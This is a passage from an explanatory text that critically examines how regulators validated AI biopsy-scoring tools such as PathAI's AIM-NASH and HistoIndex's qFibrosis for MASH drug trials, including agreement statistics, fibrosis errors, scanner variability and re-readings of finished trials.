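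In the skin photographs, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of plausible answers. Standard scoring against a single label usually gave higher accuracy than averaging over the plausible answers. When Stutz and colleagues also required the classifiers to get the second and third most likely diagnoses right, accuracy fell steeply and their ranking changed.

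The results depend on how much the researchers trust the annotators, and they can't determine the right level of trust from the data. In the liver example, counting each reading as two pieces of evidence would raise the 69% to 77%. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results over a range of trust levels, which is more honest than picking one but doesn't give a single accuracy figure.

The method also measures uncertainty only through disagreement between pathologists. If they apply the same mistaken threshold or read the same unrepresentative core, they may agree on a wrong label, which the method can then rate among the most certain in the dataset.

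## AIM-NASH: how regulators tested an AI that grades biopsies

AIM-NASH is a program that scores liver biopsies in trials of MASH drugs. PathAI, a Boston company, built it to reduce the disagreement between pathologists that had caused problems in trials such as EMMINENCE. Drug companies will use such a program only if regulators accept its scores, so PathAI asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA to "qualify" it, which means accepting it for a stated purpose in any company's trials.

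Both agencies agreed in 2025. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the tests in detail, and the agency also published PathAI's answers to two rounds of questions. The program was awkward for regulators to test because PathAI meant it to improve on pathologists' scores, but the only standard available was other pathologists' scores.

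### From marked tissue to a score

AIM-NASH works in two steps. In the first, image-recognition networks label every pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat, inflammation, a ballooned cell or scar. PathAI trained them on 116,346 marks that 76 pathologists made on slides from drug trials. The networks also learned to recognise artefacts and to ignore collagen found in a healthy liver, such as in normal portal tracts.

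Graph neural networks then use the marked slide to assign a fibrosis stage and a grade for each part of the NAS. A graph is a set of points joined by links. It lets the model use the arrangement of the marked regions as well as their size, and arrangement matters for staging fibrosis. PathAI trained these networks on whole-slide scores from ten liver pathologists, using 1,530 slides for the NAS and 1,292 for fibrosis.

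The ten pathologists differed in strictness, so the model learned a correction for each of them. If one pathologist tends to score ballooning half a grade higher than the others, the model learns to add half a grade when it predicts that pathologist's scores. The finished program leaves out these corrections. This removes consistent differences between the ten, which a majority vote can hide, but not a habit they all share.

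Of the slides used to train the model to stage fibrosis, 68% showed severe scarring (F3 or F4), 14% were F2, 13% were F1 and 5% were F0. PathAI sampled the rarer stages more often during training, which helps, but a model learns less from repeats of a few examples than from new ones.

### The clinical validation

The main test, which PathAI called the clinical validation, used 1,501 biopsies from three trials. REGENERATE, the trial of obeticholic acid, supplied 694. Another 523 came from a phase 2 trial of semaglutide, and 284 from FALCON 2, a trial of pegbelfermin in patients with cirrhosis.

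Two expert liver pathologists scored each biopsy to produce the reference labels, and a third, who did not know how they had differed, settled any disagreement. Two such panels shared the work. Eight pathologists then scored the biopsies without AI, and at least three of them read each one. Six pathologists used AIM-NASH, and each biopsy received one final AI-assisted reading.

PathAI used linear weighted kappa to measure how well the unaided and AI-assisted readings each agreed with the panel. The goal was to show that the assisted readings were non-inferior, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa (assisted minus unaided) lay above −0.1. If the interval also lay above zero, the assisted readings counted as superior.

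| Feature | Unaided readers | AI-assisted readers | Difference (95% interval) | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features and was superior on inflammation and ballooning, the two on which pathologists agree least. It made almost no difference for steatosis and fibrosis. The assisted readings stayed within the margin even when PathAI assumed the worst about their missing scores and the best about the unaided readers' missing scores. Hanna Pulaski of PathAI and colleagues, including Stephen Harrison and Arun Sanyal, also published the validation in *Nature Medicine* in 2024.

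The test was only partly independent of the program's development. Before finalizing the program, PathAI had checked it on slides that appear to come from the same semaglutide trial. It had not trained the program on those slides, so any advantage was probably small. The panel members, the unaided readers and the ten pathologists whose scores trained the program also all came from PathAI's network of contracted pathologists. If people in that network share scoring habits, the program would agree with this panel more than with an outside one.

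### Weak readers and the gain on inflammation

The large gain on inflammation depends partly on who the unaided readers were. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) includes tables of the eight readers' grades, from which kappa can be calculated for each reader. The kappa values range from 0.10 to 0.42 and average the reported 0.297. The two best readers did as well as the AI-assisted group.

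The reader with the lowest kappa gave inflammation a grade of 0 or 3 on 72% of slides, while the panel gave those grades to 4% of them. Without this reader and the next lowest, the average kappa rises to 0.35, and the gap between unaided and assisted readers shrinks by nearly half. Dropping the worst readers after seeing the results biases the average upward, so 0.35 is not a fairer estimate. But a trial sponsor who already employs a good pathologist should expect a gain of less than 0.12.

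An earlier test also casts some doubt on the size of the gain. PathAI ran the program without a pathologist on 607 biopsies from REGENERATE and two pegbelfermin trials. Kappa for inflammation was 0.412 for the program and 0.402 for unaided readers. In the clinical validation, the program's kappa was nearly the same, but the readers' was only 0.297.

When EMA asked about this, PathAI replied with percentages instead of kappas. Between the two tests, agreement with the panel rose from 57% to 64% with AIM-NASH and fell from 56% to 54% for unaided readers. On kappa, the measure PathAI had chosen for the test, only the unaided readers' agreement changed. The percentages make the program appear to have improved, but percentage agreement is sensitive to case mix, and more of the second set had an inflammation grade of 1. EMA accepted the reply.

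A comparison within the same readers gives better evidence that some of the gain is real. For a subset of slides, only 216 at most per feature, the same pathologist read each slide with and without AI, which removes differences in skill between the two groups of readers. EMA reports that agreement was clearly higher with AI for inflammation but hardly changed for steatosis and fibrosis. The gain on ballooning is also more convincing, because it was about as large in the earlier test (0.597 for the program and 0.430 for unaided readers).

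### Early fibrosis

The fibrosis kappas of 0.653 and 0.645 suggest that AIM-NASH changes little, but the assisted readers made different errors from the unaided ones. In the second round of questions, EMA asked for the results at each stage, and PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* of January 2024 gives the full comparison with the panel:

| Panel's stage | Assisted: F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Total |
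|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| F1 | 34 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 0 | 170 |
| F2 | 8 | 70 | 177 | 128 | 1 | 384 |
| F3 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 444 | 54 | 559 |
| F4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 61 | 242 | 304 |

When the panel said F1, assisted readers agreed 35% of the time and unaided readers 60%. When the panel said F3, assisted readers agreed more often, at 79% compared with 67%. AIM-NASH assigned F3 more often than the panel did, and F1 and F2 less often. A model trained mainly on F3 and F4 would be expected to do this, although the panel could also be wrong about some of these biopsies.

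PathAI also compared the two groups on whether a biopsy was F0–F1 or a higher stage. Kappa was 0.497 with AI and 0.539 without, a difference of −0.042. The confidence interval extended to −0.129, beyond the non-inferiority margin of 0.1. PathAI told EMA that the result met the non-inferiority criteria, but EMA states that it did not.

In its defence, PathAI pointed out that assisted readers agreed with the panel on whether a biopsy was F1 more often than unassisted readers did (86.8% compared with 83.7%). But only 170 of the 1,429 biopsies were F1, so a reader who never assigned F1 would have agreed with the panel 88% of the time.

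The errors matter because MASH trials usually enrol patients at F2 and F3. Assisted readers placed 77 of the panel's 170 F1 biopsies (45%) in that range, while unaided readers did so in about 22% of their readings. PathAI replied that the total would hardly change, since the panel put 943 biopsies at F2 or F3 and the assisted readers put 944 there. But the assisted readers' 944 included 140 biopsies that the panel had placed outside that range, and left out 139 of the panel's 943.

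EMA also asked whether these errors could hide a drug's effect on fibrosis. PathAI took patients from REGENERATE and FALCON 2 who had biopsies before and after treatment, and counted those whose fibrosis stage had fallen. The panel found a fall in 21% of patients, while the assisted readers and the average unaided reader both found one in 24%. PathAI concluded that AIM-NASH had no noticeable effect on response rates.

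Similar totals can again include different patients. The assisted readers agreed with the panel on whether fibrosis had improved in 78% of patients, a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.37. A reader who said that nobody had improved would have agreed on 79%. The unaided readers were hardly better, also at 79%, so the result reflects the difficulty of measuring change with two biopsies more than a special weakness of AIM-NASH. It is still poor evidence that the program correctly identifies which patients improved.

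### One pathologist or a panel

The validation compared assisted readers with single pathologists, but many MASH trials use several pathologists for each biopsy. EMA expected one pathologist using AIM-NASH to replace a panel of three, so it wrote in its first round of questions that the comparison with single readers "could be considered supportive only".

A simple model shows how much the choice of comparator matters. Suppose each pathologist's score is the true severity plus an independent error, and true severity and error each have a variance of 1. A single score then has a variance of 2. Averaging three pathologists' scores cuts the error variance to one third, so their average has a variance of 4/3. The correlation between two scores is the variance they share, here 1, divided by the square root of the product of their variances.

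| Compared with the average of three pathologists | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One other pathologist | 1 ÷ √(2 × 4/3) | 0.61 |
| The average of three other pathologists | 1 ÷ √(4/3 × 4/3) | 0.75 |
| A score with no error | 1 ÷ √(1 × 4/3) | 0.87 |

In this example, a program that scored 0.65 would beat a single pathologist but do clearly worse than a second panel. Even an error-free program could not reach 1. These scores are correlations rather than kappas, and real pathologists share some errors, but the ranking would usually be the same.

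PathAI used an even weaker comparator in its tests during development. It compared the program's agreement with a panel to the agreement between pairs of individual pathologists. On one set of slides, kappa for fibrosis was 0.70 for the program and 0.65 for the pairs. In the example above, two single pathologists have a correlation of only 0.50, but a program exactly as good as one pathologist would score 0.61 against the panel and appear better than a pathologist. The clinical validation compared both groups with the same panel, which avoided this mistake.

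At EMA's request, PathAI then built a second panel from the unaided readings. For each biopsy, it used the score that at least two of the three readers gave, or the median if all three differed. It had combined the original panel's scores in the same way. The kappas below, reported by PathAI, measure agreement with the original panel. The last column gives the difference between the second panel's kappa and the average single reader's kappa in the main analysis.

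| Feature | AI-assisted reader | Three unaided readers combined | Difference | Gain from combining three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.676 | 0.743 | −0.067 | 0.07 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.422 | 0.443 | −0.021 | 0.15 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.522 | +0.041 | 0.11 |
| Fibrosis | 0.655 | 0.719 | −0.064 | 0.07 |

One pathologist using AIM-NASH did slightly better on ballooning than a panel of three working without it, and almost as well on inflammation. On steatosis and fibrosis, the assisted pathologist performed much more like a single unassisted pathologist than like the panel.

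PathAI reported that all four results met the 0.1 margin, and EMA found the analysis "overall reassuring". But the margin was too wide for this comparison. Combining three readers raised kappa by only 0.07 for steatosis and fibrosis, so with enough biopsies an ordinary pathologist working alone could also pass as "non-inferior" to a panel. PathAI justified the margin by two measures unrelated to how much a panel improves on one reader: half the width of the bands that researchers use to describe kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.4–0.6, and the spread between pairs of its own pathologists.

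PathAI also argued that panels are themselves inconsistent, citing the two REGENERATE panels, and that a trial needs scoring to stay consistent over time. The second point has some force because AIM-NASH always gives the same image the same score, so it cannot become stricter during a trial, as the original EMMINENCE reader seems to have done. A sponsor might reasonably accept slightly worse agreement on fibrosis in return for that consistency.

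Comparisons with older studies do little to show how good the program is. EMA noted that the program's kappas for fibrosis and steatosis were lower than those of the NASH CRN's pathologists. The agency accepted PathAI's statement that the network had used linear weights, which would make the figures directly comparable. But PathAI had withdrawn that statement in January 2024, after the network's data centre confirmed using the Shrout–Fleiss method, which tends to give higher values. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in formula, and EMA's published opinion still contains the incorrect statement.

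### Why assisted readers agree with each other

Pathologists who used AIM-NASH agreed with each other almost perfectly. On up to 79 slides that more than one of them had scored, kappa between pairs was at least 0.96 for steatosis, 0.97 for ballooning and 0.91 for fibrosis, and exactly 1 for inflammation. Without AI, kappa ranged from 0.28 to 0.45 for ballooning and from −0.05 to 0.47 for inflammation.

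Most of this agreement follows from the rules. A pathologist may reject the program's score only if their own differs by at least two grades or stages, so a difference of one leaves the program's score in place. A second pathologist reviews rejected scores, and if the two cannot agree, the first one decides. Pathologists can also reject a slide if the tissue, stain or scan is inadequate.

In the clinical validation, pathologists differed from the program by one grade or stage in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two in at most 1.8%. The rule therefore kept the program's score in nearly all disagreements, which is why the assisted readers' results were almost identical to the program's alone. The largest difference was for fibrosis, where the pathologists raised kappa from 0.636 to 0.653.

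The rule is especially restrictive for ballooning, which has only three grades. If the program gives a 1, no pathologist can overrule it, because neither of the other grades is two away. AIM-NASH gave a 1 on 38% of the slides. Resolution of MASH requires a 0, so a pathologist who sees no ballooned cells in a treated patient's biopsy would have to accept the program's 1, and the patient would count as a failure. Likewise, a pathologist who sees cirrhosis cannot change a stage of F3.

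Near-perfect agreement under these conditions shows that the readers were using the same output, not that the output was correct. Even a program that called every biopsy F3 would produce perfect agreement on fibrosis among the readers who accepted its output. On inflammation, assisted readers had a kappa of 1 with each other but only 0.42 with the panel.

The pathologists may also have relied on the program more than the rule required. They reported disagreeing with it in roughly a fifth of cases, whereas pairs of unaided pathologists in the earlier test gave different scores on 30–55% of slides. Seeing a score first may have drawn them towards it. They may have seen little point in recording a one-grade difference that would change nothing, or the program may be easier to agree with than another pathologist. To find out, researchers could ask pathologists to record their own scores before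 seeing the program's.

EMA asked why a trial should keep the pathologist if the program did as well alone. PathAI answered that a new drug, a different staining protocol or other changes could produce slides unlike those the program was tested on. The pathologist also has to confirm the diagnosis, judge whether the sample is adequate and look for other diseases, none of which the program does. These are good reasons to keep a pathologist, but they don't justify stopping the pathologist from correcting a one-stage error.

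PathAI defends the restriction by arguing that free overrides would bring back the inconsistency the program is supposed to remove. EMA accepted this argument. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's effect looks different when the program's scores replace the human scores for rejected slides. That check would be of limited use if rejections remain as rare as in the validation. Comparing the program's scores with the pathologists' own, including one-grade differences, would be more informative.

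### Different scanners and missed ballooned cells

AIM-NASH always gives the same result for the same image, but rescanning a glass slide produces a slightly different image. PathAI scanned about 150 slides on three days at one site, and also at three different sites, always with the same model of scanner. PathAI then calculated how often the program gave a slide the same score across scans.

| Feature | Program, one site on different days | Program, different sites | Two pathologists |
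|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

PathAI aimed for agreement significantly above 85%. The program met this target for all four features at one site, but only for ballooning across sites. Fibrosis stage changed in about one case in eight when a different site scanned the same stained slide. If a trial scanned patients' first biopsies at one site and their last at another, some patients would appear to improve or worsen only because the site had changed.

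PathAI and the EMA both compare the program's consistency with agreement between two pathologists, which favours the program. Rescanning a slide and running the same program again is more like asking one pathologist to read it twice. In EMMINENCE, repeat readings by the same pathologist gave more consistent fibrosis stages than readings by different pathologists.

PathAI attributed some of the variation to slides that were up to five years old, and noted that a pathologist in a real trial can request a new stain or scan. But the pathologist would have to notice a problem first, and a scan that looks good can still shift the program's score by one stage. The pathologist cannot change that score. The company also suggested that laboratories use a set of control slides to check that their scanners give consistent results, which is more practical. Scanning all of a trial's slides at one site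 would avoid much of the problem.

Pathologists can also display coloured overlays that mark the features the program has found. To test these, three pathologists examined 160 small areas of tissue for each feature and judged whether the overlay had missed anything important. The lower end of the success rate's confidence interval had to be above 85%. The overlay for ballooning had a success rate of 87% but missed the target because its interval was 83–91%.

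Two of the pathologists rated the ballooning overlay a success in 96% and 94% of the areas where they saw ballooning, and the third in only 72%. The third had identified a group of ballooned cells that neither the other two nor the program had marked. As in the study by Brunt and colleagues, the result depends on whose definition of ballooning is used. The EMA concluded that the study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because a pathologist also examines the slide.

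The pathologists did not find the overlays especially helpful either. In the clinical validation, they rated the overlays useful or very useful 35–44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were neutral in 40–50% of cases.

### What the agencies approved

The EMA adopted its opinion in February 2025. The accepted context of use is as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, both for selecting patients and for measuring results. The opinion does not cover diagnosis in ordinary clinics. It also does not cover using AIM-NASH to determine whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome, which the validation was not designed to test.

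The slides must be scanned on an Aperio AT2, the only scanner model PathAI had validated, because a different scanner can change the image in ways that a person would not notice. All the validation data came from the United States, although PathAI says one of the panel's pathologists was from the United Kingdom. EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation, since MASH trials usually recruit patients around the world.

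The opinion applies only to the current, "locked" version, which does not learn from new slides. PathAI can fix software faults and make other small changes, but a major change may require a new qualification. EMA has no procedure for amending an opinion of this kind. A drug company that uses AIM-NASH must therefore document every change to the program, including minor ones, when it applies for drug approval.

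Even a locked program could become less accurate as patients, stains and laboratory procedures change. EMA warned of this and wanted continued monitoring. PathAI has promised to compare the program's scores with those of expert panels in future trials, collect extra biopsies at F0 and F1, and track how often pathologists disagree with the program by one or two points. The one-point disagreements are particularly worth watching, because a steady rise could show that the program is failing on a new kind of patient, even while the rejection rule keeps the official scores in agreement.

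FDA (2025) announced its own qualification of AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, more than five years after PathAI's first submission. AIM-NASH was the first AI tool the agency had qualified for drug development. Pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation and must review the slide as well as the program's output.

The FDA based its decision on evidence that AI-assisted readings agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. In the same announcement, it said that multiple experts currently assess each biopsy independently, and suggested that AIM-NASH could reduce the time and resources this takes. But a sponsor that replaced several experts with one assisted pathologist would be relying on evidence that compared assisted readings with those of individual pathologists. Judging by PathAI's own figures, one assisted pathologist's fibrosis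 scores would probably be more consistent than a panel's but somewhat less accurate, if agreement with another panel is a fair measure of accuracy.

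## Re-reading finished drug trials with AI

European and US regulators accepted AIM-NASH as a tool to help pathologists assign the stages and grades they already use. PathAI and other companies also make continuous scores, which can detect changes too small to move a patient to another stage. Drug companies keep the slides from finished trials, so researchers can score them again and see whether the drug looks more effective. The review *Artificial intelligence in hepatology* concludes from such re-readings that continuous scores can detect reductions in scarring that pathologists' stages miss.

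If so, trials could be smaller, and companies would abandon fewer useful drugs. Liver pathologists are divided on whether stage categories are poorly suited to measuring change in trials. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, four of 13 agreed that they are, four disagreed and five were neutral.

### A score finer than its reference

AIM-NASH's continuous fibrosis score gives each stage a band one unit wide. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network produces a raw number for each slide and learns the cut-offs that separate the stages. The program then spreads the numbers between neighbouring cut-offs evenly over one unit. Any score from 3 to 4 means F3, so a patient whose score falls from 3.9 to 3.1 improves without changing stage.

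The network learned from pathologists' stages, which did not specify where within F3 a slide belonged. The decimal therefore reflects how closely a slide resembles those that pathologists called F2 or F4. As with the stages, equal steps on this scale may not be equal changes in disease. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a change must be to matter to a patient.

Agreement with pathologists cannot show whether the decimals mean anything. A program could give every slide the correct stage and then add a random decimal. Kappa for its stages would be 1, and in a sample with equal numbers at all five stages, its scores would have a correlation of 0.98 with the stages. In a sample of that kind, Field and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the pathologist's stage and another continuous score, qFibrosis. This is good evidence that qFibrosis can distinguish F1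 from F4, but it provides very little evidence about whether a fall within F3 is real.

If the decimals do carry information, they could make trials much more powerful. For example, a trial might have 60 patients on a drug and 60 on placebo, with scores that start at random points within their stages. If the scores change by chance with a standard deviation of half a stage, and the drug lowers them by a further quarter of a stage on average, about 33% of patients on the drug and 20% on placebo would drop a stage. The trial would have roughly a 40% chance of finding a significant difference by comparing those proportions, and about a 78% chance by comparing average scores.

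### Semaglutide: a signal in the decimals

In a phase 2 trial, semaglutide, a drug also used for diabetes and weight loss, resolved MASH in more patients than placebo did but did not significantly improve fibrosis stage, as Newsome, Buchholtz and colleagues reported in *A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Subcutaneous Semaglutide in Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis*. Ratziu, Francque and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence scoring of liver biopsies in a phase II trial*, re-read the slides with PathAI's models. Slide scanning began only after the trial had started, so the re-reading covered 251 of the 320 patients. The table compares the highest dose with placebo in those 251 patients.

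| Outcome at 72 weeks | Reader | Semaglutide 0.4 mg | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | Two pathologists | 58.5% | 22.0% | 0.0001 or less |
| MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | AI | 36.9% | 11.9% | 0.0015 |
| Fibrosis improved, MASH no worse | Two pathologists | 43.1% | 28.8% | 0.19 |
| Fibrosis improved, MASH no worse | AI | 32.3% | 20.3% | 0.20 |

The AI's stages were no better than the pathologists' at detecting an effect on fibrosis. But its continuous fibrosis score fell significantly more on semaglutide than on placebo (p = 0.0099), although the share of tissue area occupied by scar did not fall significantly more.

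Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing biopsies before and after treatment, because sampling error, regression to the mean and variation in staining should affect both groups about equally. If the score's decimals were meaningless, they would produce a statistically significant difference between the groups only about one time in 20. The software also had no information about who had received the drug. Where a follow-up score was missing, Ratziu and colleagues estimated it from the placebo group, which tends to understate the drug's effect.

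However, the researchers planned the analysis after the trial had ended. They compared three doses with placebo on at least three AI measures of fibrosis (stage, continuous score and scar area). Multiplying the p-value by nine, the number of these comparisons, gives 0.09, which is no longer significant. That correction is too strict, because the measures are related and the highest dose was the natural one to test, but the uncorrected p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the study, and two authors worked for PathAI.

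Bias as well as accuracy can increase the drug effect that a method measures. For MASH resolution, the difference between semaglutide and placebo was 36.5 percentage points on the pathologists' reading and 25.0 on the AI's. The pathologists therefore separated drug from placebo better, though they may have been biased. Nobody told them who had received the drug or which biopsy came first, but semaglutide removes so much fat that they could sometimes have guessed. A pathologist who expects improvement may dismiss a doubtful ballooned cell.

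The two methods agreed on whether a patient's fibrosis had improved, worsened or stayed the same in only 49% of cases, with a linear weighted kappa of 0.22. Among patients on placebo, kappa was 0.16. At the start of the trial, the AI placed 14 patients at F0 or F4, although the trial admitted only patients at F1 to F3.

Later evidence supports the signal in the continuous score. According to ACP's *In MASH with moderate or advanced liver fibrosis, weekly semaglutide improved histologic* (2025), an interim analysis of 800 patients in the phase 3 trial found that semaglutide improved fibrosis on conventional reading. The drug may not help at every stage, since Healio (2023) reported no significant improvement in a trial of 71 patients with cirrhosis. The phase 2 pathologists' figures had also favoured the drug, at 43% against 29%, so the trial may have been too small to show a clear effect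 using fibrosis stages. A single correct signal is also not enough to estimate how often such signals are false.

### ATLAS: more responders, but the same odds ratio

ATLAS was a phase 2 trial of two drugs, cilofexor and firsocostat, in patients with F3 or F4 fibrosis. No treatment met the main target. Iyer and colleagues used AIM-NASH to re-read biopsies from patients who had received the combination or placebo, and it found more responders on the combination than the trial's pathologist had. In the combination group, fibrosis improved without MASH worsening in 27% of patients according to AIM-NASH and 19% according to the pathologist. MASH resolved in 24% and 5%, respectively, and the NAS fell by at least two points in 60% and 35%.

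A more lenient reader would also find more responders, so the comparison with placebo matters more than the number of responders. The odds ratio for improved fibrosis, which divides the odds of improvement on the drugs by the odds on placebo, was 2.2 for both AIM-NASH and the pathologist, and neither result was significant. For the fall in NAS, it was 5.1 for AIM-NASH and 5.7 for the pathologist, both significant. Iyer and colleagues emphasise that the percentage-point gap between the drugs and placebo was larger with AIM-NASH. But when responses are more common in both groups, the same odds ratio usually means a larger gap.

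They also compared the patients who had met the trial's fibrosis target, 17 on the drugs and six on placebo. Among them, the continuous fibrosis score fell further on the drugs (p = 0.02), but scar area did not fall significantly further (p = 0.21). If each of these treated patients is paired with each placebo patient, the treated patient's fibrosis score fell further in about 80% of the pairs.

That comparison is no longer randomised, because responders are selected by what happened after treatment. Random assignment only made the whole drug group comparable with the whole placebo group. Some placebo patients may have counted as responders only because the second biopsy sampled a milder patch of liver, while the drugs may have produced a different kind of responder. AIM-NASH's stages also appear to have determined who counted as a responder, because 17 of 62 treated patients is 27%, which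 matches the program's response rate and not the pathologist's. Comparing all 62 treated patients with all 37 on placebo would have avoided both problems.

The same paper includes EMMINENCE, the trial in which MSDC-0602K failed to improve biopsy results. In 80% of patients, AIM-NASH agreed with the panel of three pathologists on whether fibrosis had improved, the same rate as the average pathologist. The paper uses EMMINENCE to test agreement and ATLAS to test for a drug effect. Publishing AIM-NASH's results for the drug effect in EMMINENCE would have shown whether the program finds benefits where pathologists found none.

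Iyer and colleagues cite conference abstracts on several other trials. In FALCON 1, a trial of pegbelfermin, AIM-NASH found a significant difference in response rates that manual reading had not. In the resmetirom trials, it confirmed significant changes in the liver after treatment in phase 2 and reproduced the main results in phase 3. The resmetirom results suggest that the program can recognise an effective drug, but only FALCON 1 provides evidence on whether it is more sensitive than a pathologist.

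Companies that own the slides and the software can choose which re-readings to publish, and a short abstract has little room for measures that showed no effect. A company could make a re-reading much more convincing by naming one score and one dose before anyone runs the software, and publishing the result for every randomised patient.

### Tropifexor and the making of qFibrosis

HistoIndex's qFibrosis uses unstained tissue, which avoids variation from staining. Its microscope shines a 780-nanometre laser on the section, and collagen fibres return light at half that wavelength, an effect called second harmonic generation. Software then measures the fibres' length, width, crossings and position.

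The score depends on pathologists' staging, although the light signal does not. Liu, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *qFIBS*, measured 128 features of collagen in biopsies from 219 patients. In two-thirds of the biopsies, they used stages agreed by three pathologists to select 17 features and combine them into one index. In the remaining third, the index correlated with the stages at 0.78. This selection could have excluded a feature that responds to treatment but differs little between stages. The formula also varies between studies, and the version in *Developing a New qFIBS Model Assessing Histological Features in Pediatric Patients* uses nine features.

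*Digital pathology with artificial intelligence analyses provides greater insights* (2022) applied qFibrosis to a randomised trial of tropifexor. It covered 99 patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis; 34 had received placebo and 65 had received one of two doses of the drug for 48 weeks. The digital measurements showed reductions in fibrosis with treatment, while conventional microscopy did not.

In *Digital quantitation of bridging fibrosis and septa reveals changes in natural history*, Naoumov, Kleiner and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the 57 patients who started at F3. The people who ran the measurements did not know the treatment or which biopsy came first. Of the 17 patients on placebo, the pathologist staged 11 as unchanged, but qFibrosis classified 14 as better or worse. In one patient who stayed at F3, the index fell from 3.85 to 1.07.

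Naoumov and colleagues counted any change of at least 10% as real, because repeat measurements with their method, qFibrosis, had varied by only 5%. That threshold doesn't account for the difference between two cores from the same liver. FibroNest, a similar score that Petitjean and colleagues tested, varied by 16.7% between cores. If qFibrosis varied as much, an unchanged patient would cross the threshold about two times in three, so about 11 of the 17 placebo patients would appear to have changed even if none had.

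This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the tropifexor biopsies had a median length of 36 mm and many of Petitjean and colleagues' cores were broken. But even if cores varied by only 10%, nearly half of unchanged patients would cross the threshold. In slides on other drug trials, HistoIndex (2022) likewise classified only 7–10% of patients in each treatment group as unchanged.

Changes after treatment are almost impossible to interpret without a placebo group. Akpinar, Panzeri and colleagues (2024), in *Role of artificial intelligence in staging and assessing of treatment response*, compared biopsies from 17 patients before and after various trial treatments. They say AI detected a change in every patient, while pathologists assigned a different stage in about half. But they counted any difference as a change, including a rise in collagen area from 5.8% to 5.9%, and two biopsies almost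 never give exactly the same measurement.

Akpinar and colleagues called a patient a responder if both the area of collagen and a measure of the collagen's irregularity fell. Both fell in nine patients, both rose in four, and the two measures disagreed in the other four. If the measures had been equally likely to rise or fall together in the 13 patients where they agreed, they would have fallen in nine or more about 13% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the treatments reduced scarring, or that the software detected a reduction.

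### Less scar or less fat?

Even a well-run randomised comparison shows only that the drug changed something that affects the score. Semaglutide reduces liver fat, and *Tropifexor for nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* reports that tropifexor does too. Fat takes up space in a tissue section, so removing it can change a measurement of scar. If fat occupies 20% of a section and collagen 8%, reducing the fat to 9% raises the collagen share to 9.1%, even though the amount of collagen is the same.

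In the semaglutide trial, the share of tissue occupied by fat fell by about 11 percentage points on the highest dose and by less than one point on placebo. The loss of fat could have hidden a real reduction in scar area, which may be why the scar measurement showed no significant effect.

Naoumov and colleagues adjust their scar measurements within the lobule for lost fat. This is reasonable, but too strong an adjustment would make fat loss look like scar loss. In the 2022 analysis, patients who lost the most fat had the greatest reduction in the fine scarring around liver cells. *Tropifexor plus cenicriviroc combination versus monotherapy in nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* found a similar association in another trial. Losing fat may well allow scar to heal, but an error in the adjustment could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the adjustment with a drug that removes fat and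 is known to leave scarring unchanged.

Agreement between AIM-NASH and qFibrosis would also help. AIM-NASH uses stained slides and qFibrosis uses laser signals, so they are unlikely to share technical errors. Results from both tools support an effect in the phase 3 trial of resmetirom. Padilla reports in *Resmetirom shows antifibrotic efficacy in MASH via AI-based quantification* that continuous qFibrosis scores and qFibrosis stages both improved significantly more on the drug than on placebo after 52 weeks. But two tools can agree on a group's average and still disagree about which patients improved.

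PathAI's *Comparative analysis and cross-validation of Artificial Intelligence digital pathology* compares two companies' tools with each other and with expert pathologists, using liver biopsies from patients in LITMUS, a European research project on fatty liver disease. To test the continuous scores, researchers would need two biopsies from each patient to compare the changes that each tool measured. Patients whose stage stayed the same would be the most informative. If both tools found the same patients improving, the change in the tissue would probably be real, although both tools would still be examining the same two needle cores from each patient.

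## LITMUS and NIMBLE: comparing blood tests on the same patients

Slide-reading programs help only patients who have had a biopsy. For everyone else, liver specialists use blood tests and scans, and researchers have published dozens of these, each with its own AUROC. Ranking the tests by these figures does not work because the studies differ in their patients, the pathologists who staged the biopsies, their definitions of disease and often their equipment. Any of these differences can change an AUROC by more than a real improvement in the test would.

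### How one test can score 0.96 or 0.73

A test's AUROC depends on the mix of stages in the sample, as the earlier example of ten patients showed. Suppose the results of a blood test for significant fibrosis (F2 or higher) follow a bell curve within each stage, and the average rises by 0.6 standard deviations with each stage. The test then ranks 66% of pairs correctly when the two patients are one stage apart, 80% at two stages, 90% at three and 96% at four. The AUROC is the average of these figures over all pairs in the sample that include one patient with significant fibrosis and one without.

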